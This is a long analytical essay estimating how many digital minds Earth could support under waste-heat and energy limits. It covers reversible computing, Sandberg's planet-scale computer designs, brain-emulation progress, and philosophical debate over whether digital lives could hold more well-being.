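S is the sunlight falling on each square metre that faces the Sun, about 1,360 watts. Dividing by 4 averages it over the whole globe, because a sphere has four times the area of a disc of the same radius. A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3, and Q is the added heat per square metre. On the right, T is the surface temperature, σ is the constant that links temperature to radiated heat (5.67 × 10^-8), and τ accounts for the heat that the atmosphere sends back down.

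For small amounts of added heat, the equation reduces to a simple rule, in which ΔT is the warming:

ΔT ÷ T ≈ Q ÷ [(1 − A) × S]

With an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, warming of 1 kelvin (the same as 1 degree Celsius) corresponds to:

Q ≈ 0.7 × 1,360 ÷ 288 ≈ 3.3 watts per square metre

3.3 × 5.1 × 10^14 square metres ≈ 1.7 × 10^15 watts

That is about 80 times the power humanity uses today and happens to match the 1 percent of sunlight Newberry sets aside for digital minds. At 20 watts each, it would run 85 trillion minds while keeping the biosphere alive. At 0.03 watts each, it would run about 6 × 10^16 minds. If each mind needed only 10^15 erasures a second, it would run about 6 × 10^20.

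Balbi and Lingam also collect estimates of when heat becomes disastrous. The full equation, without the shortcut for small amounts of heat, gives the power at which each threshold would arrive:

| Warming | Expected effect | Added heat per square metre | Total power | Minds at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | Moderate extra warming | 3.3 W | 1.7 × 10^15 W | 8.5 × 10^13 |
| 6 K | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 20 W | 1.0 × 10^16 W | 5 × 10^14 |
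| 12 K | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 W | 2.2 × 10^16 W | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 42 K | Loss of much of the planet's liquid water | 172 W | 8.8 × 10^16 W | 4.4 × 10^15 |

Allowing 42 kelvins of warming instead of 1 would increase the population only about fiftyfold. Better hardware could increase it far more without harming anything alive, so a custodian that cared at all about the biosphere would have little reason to overheat the planet to support more minds.

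The model leaves out changes in clouds, ice and the make-up of the air, so Balbi and Lingam expect it to underestimate warming. When they tested it on a forecast of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 kelvin of warming, while a detailed climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54. If the same error applied worldwide, a limit of 1 kelvin of warming would allow 2.2 to 2.7 watts of waste heat per square metre. Heat lost at power stations would also count towards the allowance. If stations turned only a third of their heat into electricity, the allowance would support about 28 trillion minds at 20 watts each.

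People could, however, make room for more computers by making Earth reflect more sunlight. If it reflected 31 percent instead of 30, it would absorb 3.4 fewer watts per square metre, enough to cancel the heat from all 85 trillion minds. Marchetti relied on the same method for his trillion people. Without it, the 20 watts per square metre of waste heat they produced would warm the planet by about 6 kelvin and could destroy much of the wild nature he hoped to preserve.

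Growth could use up the heat allowance quickly. Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800, and at that rate it would increase 80-fold in roughly 220 years. If it doubled every month, as Hanson imagines for an economy of emulations, the same increase would take less than seven months. An Earth-bound digital society would therefore need a firm limit on its energy use almost from the start, imposed by either its own members or the custodian.

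### Why solar power adds less heat

Sunlight that falls on a desert warms the sand, which later radiates the heat away. If a solar panel catches the same light and sends the energy to a computer, the computer releases the heat instead, and the planet's total hardly changes. The extra warming comes only from light that the sand would have reflected into space and the darker panel absorbs. Balbi and Lingam give it as:

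Added heat = P × (A − Aₛ) ÷ (1 − Aₛ)

P is the power the panels absorb, and Aₛ is the share of light they reflect. Panels that reflect nothing add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they absorb, while nuclear fuel adds a full watt of heat per watt of power. Panels as reflective as the ground they cover would add no heat. By the same reasoning, dark panels floating on a dark sea should warm the planet less than dark panels on pale sand.

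With perfectly black panels, an allowance of 3.3 watts per square metre would permit:

3.3 ÷ 0.3 = 11 watts per square metre, or 5.6 × 10^15 watts in all

At 20 percent efficiency, that would supply 1.1 × 10^15 watts of electricity, enough for about 56 trillion minds at 20 watts each. Nuclear stations with one-third efficiency could run half as many minds for the same warming, though perfectly efficient nuclear generators could run more than either. Covering 1 percent of Earth with black panels, as in the corrected version of Newberry's estimate, would warm the surface by at most about 0.3 kelvin. The 8.5 trillion minds in that estimate could therefore probably coexist with the biosphere even if their hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

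### A hotter planet and its fuel

If nothing on the surface needed to stay alive, the planet could run much hotter. Because radiated heat rises as the fourth power of temperature, and the cost of erasing a bit only in proportion to it, the number of bits a planet can erase each second rises as the cube:

Erasures a second = (area × σT^4) ÷ (kT ln 2), which is proportional to T^3

For a bare Earth without an atmosphere, run entirely on its own fuel, this gives:

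| Surface temperature | Power radiated | Erasures a second | Minds at 10^19 erasures a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.3 × 10^17 W | 8 × 10^37 | 8 × 10^18 |
| 600 K | 3.7 × 10^18 W | 6.5 × 10^38 | 6.5 × 10^19 |
| 3,000 K | 2.3 × 10^21 W | 8 × 10^40 | 8 × 10^21 |

In the bottom row, the planet would be glowing lava, and the hardware would have to work at that temperature. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts the melting point of any molecular material at no more than about 3,600 kelvin, so the hardware couldn't run much above 3,000 kelvin. At 3,000 kelvin, the planet would run only a thousand times as many minds as at 300 kelvin, while using 10,000 times the power.

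Sunlight could not supply that power, and Earth's own fuel might not last. The table below compares the fuel stocks. The figure for uranium uses Marchetti's estimate that it could supply 10^16 watts for 1,000 years. The fusion figures use standard values. The oceans weigh 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms, and each tonne of seawater contains about 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Complete fusion releases 3.4 × 10^14 joules per kilogram of deuterium. Ordinary hydrogen makes up a ninth of the weight of water and would release 6.3 × 10^14 joules per kilogram. A mind running on 20 watts uses 6.3 × 10^8 joules a year.

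| Source | Calculation | Energy (joules) | Subjective life-years at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in seawater | 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^10 seconds | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 1.4 × 10^21 × 3.3 × 10^-5 × 3.4 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Sunlight absorbed over 5 billion years | 1.2 × 10^17 × 1.6 × 10^17 seconds | 1.9 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^25 |
| All the hydrogen in the oceans | 1.4 × 10^21 ÷ 9 × 6.3 × 10^14 | 10^35 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
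| Earth's whole mass turned into energy | 5.9 × 10^24 × (3 × 10^8)² | 5.3 × 10^41 | 8 × 10^32 |

Deuterium could supply 1.7 × 10^15 watts, enough to warm Earth by 1 kelvin, for about 300 million years. A planet at 3,000 kelvin would use it up in about 220 years. Erasing a bit at that temperature also takes ten times as much energy as at 300 kelvin. A hot planet would therefore have more people alive at once but fewer subjective life-years in total, so it makes sense only if the goal is a large population at a single moment.

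Over the Sun's remaining life, sunlight will supply Earth with about 1,200 times as much energy as fusing the planet's deuterium could. Fusing ordinary hydrogen could in principle yield five times as much as sunlight, but nobody knows how to do that outside a star, and it would use up the oceans. The planet's mass is by far the largest store of energy. Converting a millionth of it would provide 28 times the lifetime supply of sunlight and leave Earth almost unchanged. No known machine can do this with ordinary matter, so for now the Sun is the best energy source for a long-lived digital population.

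### How far present machines are from these limits

Ho and colleagues estimate that one 16-bit arithmetic operation on a modern chip uses about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules. That is 5 × 10^7 times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Moving data adds more, since fetching one bit from main memory takes over 30 times as much energy as the operation itself. Chips therefore use very roughly 10^8 times the Landauer limit for each operation. If an operation must erase 10^4 bits even with perfect transistors, though, most of that gap comes from the way computers do arithmetic, and they would cut the energy of the arithmetic itself only about 5,000-fold.

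Ho and colleagues think that today's kind of chip could become about 200 times as efficient as it was in 2023, with a best estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Running 10^15 of these operations a second would take about 0.2 watts, a hundredth of what a brain uses. If four-bit operations were enough to run a human mind, the 1.7 × 10^15 watts that would warm Earth by 1 kelvin could run 8 × 10^15 people, about 90 times the number at brain-like efficiency, without a new kind of computing.

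Actual brain simulations are far less efficient. At 150 femtojoules each, 10^15 operations a second should take only 150 watts. But in a 2023 project that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a simplified model of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses kept 14,012 graphics processors busy and still ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. If each processor drew 300 watts, which is an assumption, running the model at human speed would take:

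14,012 × 300 × (65 to 119) ≈ 270 million to 500 million watts

All the sunlight Earth absorbs would power only 240 million to 440 million such simulations, far fewer than the number of people alive today. Much of the inefficiency comes from moving data between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled while the speed of links between chips has grown by a factor of only 1.4. Programs that update a synapse only when a signal arrives, instead of 10,000 times a second, could cut the computation needed by a few orders of magnitude.

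A biologically detailed human emulation running at normal speed would need an exascale cluster, a machine that performs at least 10^18 operations a second. Such machines exist, but nobody has the measurements needed to emulate a person on one. Researchers at the Allen Institute expect that even with enough computing power, scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their wiring and the chemicals they release.

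Flies are the best test of brain emulation so far. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, connected to a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model's synapses can't change, so the fly can't form a memory. A human emulation with the same limitation would be a poor candidate for a continuing life, even if it spoke well. The human-scale computing estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out long-term learning, so they may be too low for a mind that could form long-term memories.

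A larger map followed in September 2026, covering the roughly 166,700 neurons of a male fly's brain and the nerve cord that controls its body. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced it, and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) answered that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations Mineault could examine lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said the fly had overlearned a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. The Allen Institute's researchers think full emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly in Eon's model.

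Other kinds of digital mind will probably become common much sooner. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, forecasts hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts AI systems that show enough outward signs of a mind, such as steady goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn. They need not be conscious, and none has to resemble a human brain inside. Many would be virtual friends, which Shiller assumes are active for only six hours a week:

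1 billion × 6 ÷ 168 hours ≈ 36 million running at any moment

These forecasts are therefore weak evidence about when human digital minds will exist. They are more useful for judging what would limit the number of minds. Shiller expects computing power to exceed what people want to use for digital minds, so demand would limit their number before hardware did. Earth's physical limit is thousands to trillions of times higher than any population in the forecast. A digital Earth might stay far below that limit simply because nobody with power wanted more minds.

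### What would settle the number

The largest uncertainty is how much computing an emulation needs. It could change the population by a factor of 10^15, so measuring it would narrow the range more than any advance in chips or climate science. The number of bits erased per operation could change the population by a factor of 10^4. Giving computers all of Earth's absorbed sunlight, rather than only the 1.7 × 10^15 watts that warm the surface by 1 kelvin, would multiply the population by about 70.

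Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way to measure how much detail a simulated brain needs, starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies. With recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same animal, researchers could build a very detailed model and remove one kind of detail at a time until it stopped behaving like the animal. If simple neurons with the right connections were enough, the needs of a simulated human mind would probably lie near the bottom of the range. If the model failed without the states of individual proteins, 20 watts per mind might be an ambitious target even for very advanced hardware.

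An animal test could still miss details that matter only in people, such as those behind memories that last for decades. A human emulation would have to run for years, learning and remembering as the person it copies did, before anyone could be confident of the number. Until then, the safest estimate is that Earth could power 85 trillion minds at 20 watts each with 1 kelvin of warming. This estimate is the safest because it assumes only that engineers can match the human brain's efficiency in both computing and power supply.

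## What reversible computing would add

A computer that hardly ever erased information could in principle run far more minds on the same sunlight, though it would need more hardware and would work more slowly. Both matter and power would then limit the population. That could favour Earth, which has a lot of matter relative to the sunlight it receives.

### Computing without erasing

An ordinary computer erases information at almost every step. If it adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, the original numbers can't be recovered, because 2 and 5 give the same result. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards. But leftover data soon fills its memory, and erasing that data would give off the heat the computer was built to avoid.

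Charles Bennett published a solution in 1973, which *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (Vitányi, 2005) explains. The machine runs a program forwards and records every step in a history. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which destroys no information. Finally, it runs the program backwards, using the history to undo each step, until only the original input and the copied answer remain.

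This doubles the work, and the history grows with every step, so a mind that ran for years would need an enormous memory. Bennett's later version divides the program into segments and saves occasional snapshots of the whole machine. It runs backwards to clear each snapshot once it has reached the next one it needs. Vitányi gives the cost of running k^n segments this way as (2k − 1)^n segment runs, with n(k − 1) + 1 snapshots in memory. For a program of 1,024 segments, the choices include:

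| k | n | Snapshots in memory | Segment runs | Work compared with an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 2 times |
| 32 | 2 | 63 | 3,969 | 3.9 times |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 59,049 | 58 times |

An emulation could therefore avoid most erasures by doing about four times the work and storing a few dozen copies of its state. If repeated and undone steps don't count as experience, the extra work is overhead.

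Some erasure is unavoidable, because any finite memory eventually fills up. The least a machine must erase to clear a record is the length of the record's shortest description, so it can compress repetitive data first and erase very little. Forgetting would also be cheap for a digital mind. If it permanently discarded a billion bits a second, which is an assumed figure, the minimum cost would be:

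10^9 × 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 3 × 10^-12 watts

Noise is a more serious problem. In an idealized reversible computer, perfectly hard balls bounce around a frictionless table and their collisions carry out the calculation. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) quotes Bennett's finding that even the changing gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would scramble the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. A real machine must keep correcting such errors, and each correction discards information about what went wrong, which gives off heat.

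### Why more, slower devices do more computing

Moving electric charge gently wastes less energy than moving it suddenly. "Adiabatic" circuits exploit this by raising and lowering their voltages gradually. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such circuits, describes the exchange of speed for energy as roughly one for one, so halving the speed halves the heat per operation. Suppose that each device performs f operations a second and gives off heat b × f per operation, where b is a constant that depends on the hardware. If N devices share a total power P:

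Power per device = b × f × f = b × f²

P = N × b × f², so f = √(P ÷ (N × b))

Total operations a second = N × f = √(N × P ÷ b)

If a reversible computer has a hundred times as many devices and the same power, each device runs ten times slower, but the computer does ten times as much computing in total. An ordinary computer gains nothing from extra devices once it is using all its available power, because it can't reduce the heat per erasure below the Landauer limit.

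A computer's power has to enter through its surface and its heat has to leave the same way, so usable power grows with surface area, A, while the number of devices grows with volume, V. Sustained computing can therefore grow at most in proportion to A for ordinary machines and √(A × V) for reversible ones. Earley proved that no known kind of computer, classical or quantum, can scale better than the reversible limit. Doubling a sphere's radius gives an ordinary machine 4 times as much computing and a reversible one about 5.7 times as much. Most of the inside of a large ordinary computer would have to stay idle or serve as storage.

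The proof assumes that known physics holds, that hardware has a maximum density, and that only a limited amount of power can pass through each square metre of surface. Gravity changes the result only for machines hundreds of millions of kilometres in size, so it doesn't matter for a machine the size of Earth. Disturbances from outside also arrive through the surface, so a machine of any size has enough cooling to correct them if they are weak. Errors from inside, such as those caused by radioactive decay, grow with volume, so above some size correcting them would use up all the cooling, and the advantage over ordinary machines would start to disappear.

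The proof also assumes that every device works independently, which describes a brain poorly. Earley warns that the heat from communication may be "even prohibitive". In *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers*, Earley (2021) examined machines whose parts interact or share resources. The interactions undermined the √(A × V) result for molecular computers, though reversible machines could still scale better than ordinary ones. Any whole-planet estimate based on √(A × V) is therefore an upper limit for the planet's hardware.

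### Earth as reversible hardware

Earley's example of a fairly modest design can be scaled up to Earth. It uses particles about 10 nanometres across, each making about one random step a second. A small supply of energy makes forward steps slightly more common than backward ones, and the difference between them is useful computing. For this kind of machine, b is 2kT divided by the number of steps that each particle attempts per second, or about 8.3 × 10^-21 at 300 kelvin. If every particle occupies a cube 10 nanometres wide, a cubic metre holds 10^24 of them. The whole planet would hold about 1.08 × 10^45, and with all the sunlight Earth absorbs they could make:

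√(1.08 × 10^45 × 1.2 × 10^17 ÷ 8.3 × 10^-21) ≈ 1.25 × 10^41 net steps a second

An ordinary computer with the same power could make at most 4 × 10^37 erasures a second. The gain depends on how much of the planet becomes hardware:

| Hardware | Net steps a second | Compared with the ordinary limit | Time for one particle to make a net step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 metre thick | 8.6 × 10^37 | about 2 times | 6 seconds |
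| Layer 1.35 kilometres thick | 3.2 × 10^39 | about 80 times | 3.6 minutes |
| Whole planet | 1.25 × 10^41 | about 3,000 times | 2.4 hours |

Using the whole planet instead of a 1.35-kilometre layer takes about 1,600 times as much hardware but produces only 40 times as much computing. Each additional tonne adds less computing than the one before, but it always adds some, so anyone trying to maximize digital life would have a reason to dismantle the planet. If avoiding erasures takes four times the work, the whole-planet gain from reversible computing falls from a factor of 3,000 to about 800.

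Minds on the whole-planet machine would also live very slowly. Neurons can fire about 100 times a second, so a second of experience might need at least 100 steps in a row. At 2.4 hours a step, that takes ten days, which is about a million times slower than a human. The planet would produce more subjective life-years in total, but they would be spread over far more minds. If each particle attempted a million steps a second instead of one, total computing would rise a thousandfold and each net step would take about 9 seconds. The factor of 3,000 therefore depends heavily on a guess about how fast the particles attempt steps.

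Reversible computing would make it easier to keep Earth's ecosystems alive. Limiting warming from waste heat to 1 kelvin would cut ordinary computing about 70-fold, compared with using all the absorbed sunlight. It would cut reversible computing by only a factor of √70, or about 8, if the amount of hardware stayed the same. People could build the machines underground and leave most of the surface to forests, although getting heat out through the rock would be difficult.

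### Sandberg's planet-sized computers

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, worked out designs for computers on this scale. *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999) describes one called Zeus. According to *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021), Zeus is a sphere of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across, with 1.8 times the mass of Earth. A shield around it blocks radiation and carries radiators that shed its heat, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power.

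Zeus does almost all its computing and data storage in an outer shell about 1.35 kilometres thick. More than 99.9 percent of its volume contains optical links, even though Sandberg assumes that only 1 percent of connections run over long distances. If an Earth-sized machine were also limited to computing in its outer 1.35 kilometres, its gain would be about 80 instead of 3,000.

A solid machine this large might also collapse under its own weight. In an article reposted by StatNano (2024), Sandberg points out that no material is stronger than its molecular bonds allow. The article suggests spreading a planet's matter into a swarm of separate computers, which would also catch more sunlight. But the swarm would give humanity more than Earth's share of the Sun's output, so a custodian that offered only Earth might not allow it.

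Cooling also limits a computer's size. Sandberg's essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers circuits made from quantum dots (specks of material small enough to trap single electrons). At full speed, they give off about 62,000 watts per cubic metre. A sphere of them that cooled only by glowing at 3,600 kelvin could have a radius of at most 470 metres. Running the circuits at 3 percent of full speed cuts their heat a thousandfold and allows a radius of 470 kilometres. The larger machine has a billion times the volume, so even at 3 percent speed it does about 30 million times as much computing.

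Pumping coolant through a computer allows it to be larger, but the pipes take up space. In Sandberg's model, less than 1 percent of a sphere one kilometre in radius could be used for computing at full speed, compared with 86 percent at 3 percent speed. At a radius of 1,000 kilometres, pipes again fill nearly all of the sphere. He concludes that any planet-sized computer would have to be reversible or mostly passive storage.

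Signals would need about 0.04 seconds to cross an Earth-sized machine. If all its parts had to stay synchronized, the machine could complete only about 25 cycles a second. This would severely limit a single giant mind that thought much faster than a human, but it would barely affect separate minds, because each could fit into a small volume. Light crosses a machine 10 metres wide in about 33 billionths of a second. Friends on opposite sides of the planet could talk normally if they lived at human speed, but at a thousand times human speed, each message would seem to take 40 seconds to arrive.

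A population of separate minds would also need far fewer long links than Zeus, so more of its hardware could compute. This is a good reason to expect an Earth-sized machine to do better than the 80-fold gain, if its builders can solve the cooling problem.

### Whether this changes Earth's share

Efficiency cancels out of Earth's share when computing depends only on power. With reversible computers, total computing depends on √(N × P), so Earth's share becomes:

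√(Earth's share of the matter × Earth's share of the power)

The Solar System shows how much this helps. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. The Sun has about 333,000 times Earth's mass, and all the planets together have about 447 times. Suppose Earth uses all its matter and intercepted sunlight, while settlers use the Sun's whole output:

| Matter available in the Solar System | Earth's share of the matter | Earth's share of the computing | Gain over Earth's share of sunlight |
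|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole mass | 3.0 × 10^-6 | 3.7 × 10^-8 | about 80 times |
| The planets only | 2.2 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | about 2,200 times |
| Earth only | 1 | 2.1 × 10^-5 | about 47,000 times |

The last row is an upper limit, since Earth can't hold more than all the usable matter. If other stars have similar amounts of matter around them, Earth's share of the reachable universe grows by the same factors. That share was 5 × 10^-30 when counted by starlight. With reversible computing, it rises to about 4 × 10^-28 if settlers can use the mass of stars, 10^-26 if they can use only planets, and 2 × 10^-25 at the upper limit. The gap between Earth and the reachable universe, roughly thirty orders of magnitude, therefore narrows by two or three, and by fewer than five at the upper limit.

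Reversible computing would raise Earth's share only if people turned a lot of the planet into computers. If the settlers use the mass of their stars, Earth's share doesn't rise at all until more than 1/6,700 of the planet has become computers. That is about 9 × 10^20 kilograms, or a layer of rock roughly 650 metres thick over the whole globe. If people left the planet mostly intact, their share could be smaller than their share of sunlight.

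Settlers would also benefit from the cold of space, though by less than the factor of 110 for ordinary computers. In Earley's molecular machines, b is proportional to temperature, so the same cooling would increase computing by a factor of only √110, or about 10, if the particles still moved as quickly. That would still cancel a large part of Earth's gain.

### Reversible chips so far

The best-tested recent chip is Ice River, from Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded. In August 2025 it used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Ice River has reversible logic and an on-chip power supply that moves energy back and forth like a pendulum. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who worked on reversible test systems in the 1990s, considers it the first chip to combine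 the two.

Other reports gave higher figures. Kahn (2025) reported in May that early component tests suggested the technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a 1.77-fold improvement in energy recovery over a conventional circuit, although its headline gives the figure as "177 fold". The 30 percent saving is the most useful of these numbers because it comes from comparing whole computations. If running a mind took 30 percent less power, the same supply could run 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as many minds.

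A simple test chip can't show what a mature design could do. Earley told eeNews Europe that the engineers had concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic simple, with adders and circuits that pass bits along a line. With its second chip, Vaire is focusing more on logic and on competing with ordinary chips in speed, power and size. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that slow operation is still a drawback. Engineers can compensate by packing the cool-running chips more closely, but the extra chips cost money.

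Reversible logic can save energy long before hardware gets near the Landauer limit. *RENESIS* explains that a circuit can recover its electric charge only if it also undoes the computation that put the charge there. If it erases the result instead, it loses the full energy of switching, which in present chips is far above the Landauer limit. But undoing the computation requires extra wires and steps, so the tool calculates for each circuit whether the energy recovered is worth the overhead.

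Superconducting devices come much closer to the Landauer limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 8-bit adder that gave off 24kT per junction, or about 35 times the limit at its operating temperature. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a memory bit that uses an estimated 5 times the limit to flip. It works at −269 °C (about 4 kelvin), so it needs a refrigerator.

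Suppose the 5-fold figure refers to the limit at 4 kelvin, which is 1/75 of the limit at 300 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator would release 75 joules into a 300-kelvin room for each joule of heat from the device. The whole system would therefore give off 5 times the room-temperature limit, and with a real refrigerator it would give off more. Cooling the hardware helps suppress noise, but on a warm planet it doesn't lower the minimum heat the whole system must release.

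To show that large gains are possible, engineers would need to slow a chip down and measure its total energy use, including its power supply and any refrigeration. Energy per operation should fall in proportion to speed until the current that transistors leak even when idle stops the decline, which sets the greatest saving the hardware can offer. A stronger test would run a hundred times as many devices on the same total power, with the devices exchanging signals as often as neurons do. If the machine completed ten times as much useful work, after correcting its errors and reversing its steps to clear intermediate results, communication would not have cancelled the gain. If it completed only slightly more, there would be little reason to turn more of the planet into hardware for digital minds.

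## How much better digital lives could be

Efficient hardware only increases the number of lives, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could also get far more well-being from the same resources than biological humans can. They call such a being a super-beneficiary. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined these beings in 1974 as "utility monsters", a name Shulman and Bostrom avoid because it could be offensive.

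They list nine routes to this efficiency, and several depend on a particular theory of well-being. Hedonism measures well-being by pleasure and pain, and preference theories measure it by how far people get what they want. Objective-list theories hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people, and not only because people enjoy or want them.

| Route | Theory of well-being it needs | Already in the population figures? |
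|---|---|---|
| Fast copying | Almost any | Yes |
| Cheaper living | Almost any | Yes, apart from better health and comfort |
| Faster thinking | Any that counts subjective time | Yes, if power is fixed |
| More pleasure and less pain | Hedonism, or a list that includes pleasure | No |
| Pleasures beyond the human range | Hedonism, or a list that includes pleasure | No |
| Easily met preferences | Preference theory | No |
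| Stronger preferences | Preference theory, with a way to compare strength between minds | No |
| More knowledge, friendship and achievement | Objective list | No |
| Larger or smaller minds | Depends on how well-being grows with size | No, and few such minds would be human |

### Gains already counted

Shulman and Bostrom give an example of cheaper living. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year:

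10 minds × 12 months ÷ 1 human-month = 120

The same energy supports 120 times as many digital life-years as human ones, not counting any change in their quality. Each digital mind would therefore use 1/120 of a human's power. If we count the 2,000 watts of sunlight that crops and pasture absorb for each person, that is about 17 watts, close to what a brain uses. If we count only the 100 watts in a person's food, it is 0.8 watts, which would require hardware much more efficient than a brain. In both cases, 120 is already a digital multiplier for equal power, so multiplying it by the multipliers calculated earlier would count the same energy saving twice.

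David Mathers finds a related confusion in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route they give to creating one is that software is easy to copy. A trillion minds that each benefit normally may have more total well-being than humanity, but that doesn't make any of them a super-beneficiary. A large total also doesn't prove efficiency, because the minds might use a large amount of resources. The best reply is that the population would be efficient as a group if each mind needed few resources to run, and that a planet's total well-being doesn't depend on whether a few minds or many enjoy it. Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may have just put the point in the wrong section. But the distinction matters for how well each person lives, because copying minds doesn't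 by itself improve any individual's life.

Mathers also objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital living would be cheap. Today's brain simulations support this objection, since they use millions of times as much power as a brain.

Speed is also easy to double count, because at fixed power a faster mind leaves room for fewer others and adds no subjective life-years. Shulman and Bostrom accept that faster minds need more hardware, at a cost that rises roughly in proportion to speed at first and more steeply near the limits of technology. On reversible hardware, where doubling a device's speed takes four times the power, running minds faster would reduce total subjective life-years. Speed mainly benefits individuals, because someone who expected the power to last only a century could use a larger share of it to live for thousands of subjective years.

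Subjective years may also be the wrong unit. Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that a pain is no worse merely because it feels longer. One theory of felt duration is that time seems to slow down, as drivers report after crashes, when our thoughts speed up relative to outside events. Another is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and more frames make an event feel longer. Mogensen sees no reason why faster thoughts or extra frames should matter in themselves.

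In the main counterexample, the brain activity of a woman called Simone is recorded from birth to death. Computers replay the recording at different speeds, so one copy of her lives her whole life in under an hour and another takes decades. Many people think both lives go equally well because they feel the same from the inside. Mogensen answers that an unchanging two-second pain could feel the same at every instant as a one-second pain, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

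If clock time were the right measure of pleasure, the best use of Earth's power might be to run everyone very slowly. The 20 watts that run one mind at human speed could run 100 minds at a hundredth of the speed. Together they would live the same number of subjective years but have 100 times as many calendar years of pleasure. One reader of Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, objected that slowing a processor's clock only lengthens the pause between steps, which should matter no more than time spent unconscious. This is a good reason to keep counting subjective years, but a weaker one if experience persists through the pause, as a picture stays on a screen between refreshes, which Mogensen thinks is possible.

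### What could make each year better

Better health is the least controversial improvement, because almost every theory of well-being would count it as a benefit. Digital people need not suffer from disease, ageing, pollution or bad weather. Shulman and Bostrom also expect virtual homes and journeys to cost less than real ones, so people could live in comfort that only the rich can afford today. But ending illness and ageing may not raise well-being by much. If, for illustration, illness and ageing now reduce well-being by a fifth, removing them would make life 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as good.

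Changing the balance of pleasure and pain could do more. Human psychology evolved to spread genes, and it rations enjoyment. Food is most enjoyable when we are hungry, and repeated pleasures become dull. Engineers could loosen these limits in a digital mind. Suppose somebody feels good 60 percent of the time and bad 40 percent of the time, with equal intensity:

0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

If that person felt good all the time, the balance would be 1, or five times as high. For someone whose time was 51 percent good and 49 percent bad, the same change would make the balance 50 times as high. A person whose good and bad hours cancelled exactly would have no quality factor, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. A very large factor may therefore mean only that ordinary lives are barely better than neutral.

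Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it endlessly. A hedonist could accept that, but someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods could not. The same problem affects minds built to excel at one good, such as knowledge, if they neglect the rest. Designers might avoid it by keeping curiosity strong, so that people moved on to new activities without first having to get bored with the old ones.

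Shulman and Bostrom also suggest, more tentatively, that digital minds could feel pleasures stronger than any a human brain can produce. They argue that an animal can lose more in a few seconds than it can gain. Staying in a fire for a moment can end its chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable benefit. Natural selection would therefore have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers would not be bound by this pressure, so they might be able to create pleasures as intense as the worst pains. In an earlier essay, Shulman took as a default assumption that the most efficient possible pleasure would need no more energy than equally intense pain.

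The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* accepts that sudden losses probably mattered more to our ancestors than sudden gains, but questions whether pleasure is the opposite of pain. Perhaps desires motivate us and satisfying them only brings relief, in which case nothing feels better than being completely undisturbed. If so, the best life for a digital mind would be one without suffering. The Center also argues that no amount of happiness can morally outweigh suffering, even if the two are equally intense.

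Mathers has a different doubt, which is whether the strongest possible pleasure can differ between minds at all, since it is hard to say what makes one person's pleasure more intense than another's. A reader replied that engineers could copy a human brain and change it step by step, with each change making the same experience stronger. Comparing neighbouring versions would be much easier than comparing two unrelated minds. The reader also pointed out that the worst pain might be 20 times as intense as the best pleasure for one person and 40 times for another, in which case their scales couldn't match at both ends. Mathers conceded that this probably defeats the simplest version of the doubt, which puts everyone on the same scale.

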